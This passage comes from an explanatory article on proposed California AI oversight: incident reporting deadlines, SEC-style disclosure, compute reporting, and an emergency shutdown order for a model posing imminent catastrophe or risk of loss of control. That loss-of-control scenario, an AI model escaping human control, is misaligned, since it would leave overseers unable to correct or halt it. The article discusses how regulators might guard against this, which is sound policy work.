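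Sceptics noticed that the request suited OpenAI because it could advertise its models' power and take credit for restraint. Nathan Calvin, who has followed the company's lobbying on the bill, still welcomed the request. He wrote that the idea that a model can be dangerous before release is new to policymakers, and that it helps to hear this from OpenAI.

**Incidents in financial filings.** The SEC could require publicly traded AI developers to report AI incidents to investors, as it already requires publicly traded mine owners to report their safety records. Mines became safer under that rule, so a similar rule for AI might make developers more careful. It would give little early warning, because investors can't stop a test, and it would not cover private developers.

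The panel recommends cutting the deadline for reporting critical safety incidents from 15 days to 48 hours and widening the range of incidents that developers must report. The shorter deadline would have made no difference in July, when OpenAI went public a day after tracing the attack. It could have mattered for the wiki, which OpenAI's leadership knew about for weeks, if the wider definition covered it. The panel would also make developers disclose how much computing power they use to automate AI development, which would give regulators one of the few numbers they could track over time.

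The recommendation that got the most attention, an emergency shutdown order, would let state officials halt a model if they had compelling evidence of an imminent catastrophe or a serious risk that people would lose control of it. The order would take effect immediately, and the developer could challenge it in court. Officials would have to use the least restrictive measure that works and lift the order when the danger passed. Xavier Becerra, the governor-elect, has promised to move quickly on shutdown authority and incident reporting, but both need the legislature's approval.

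The DEA's experience suggests that officials may seldom use such a power. Its immediate suspensions became rare, partly because its lawyers began asking for more proof. California's officials would have to judge an unfamiliar model within hours, against a standard that the July breach would probably not have met. The order would be most useful if verifiers were already inside the company and had told the state what to look for.
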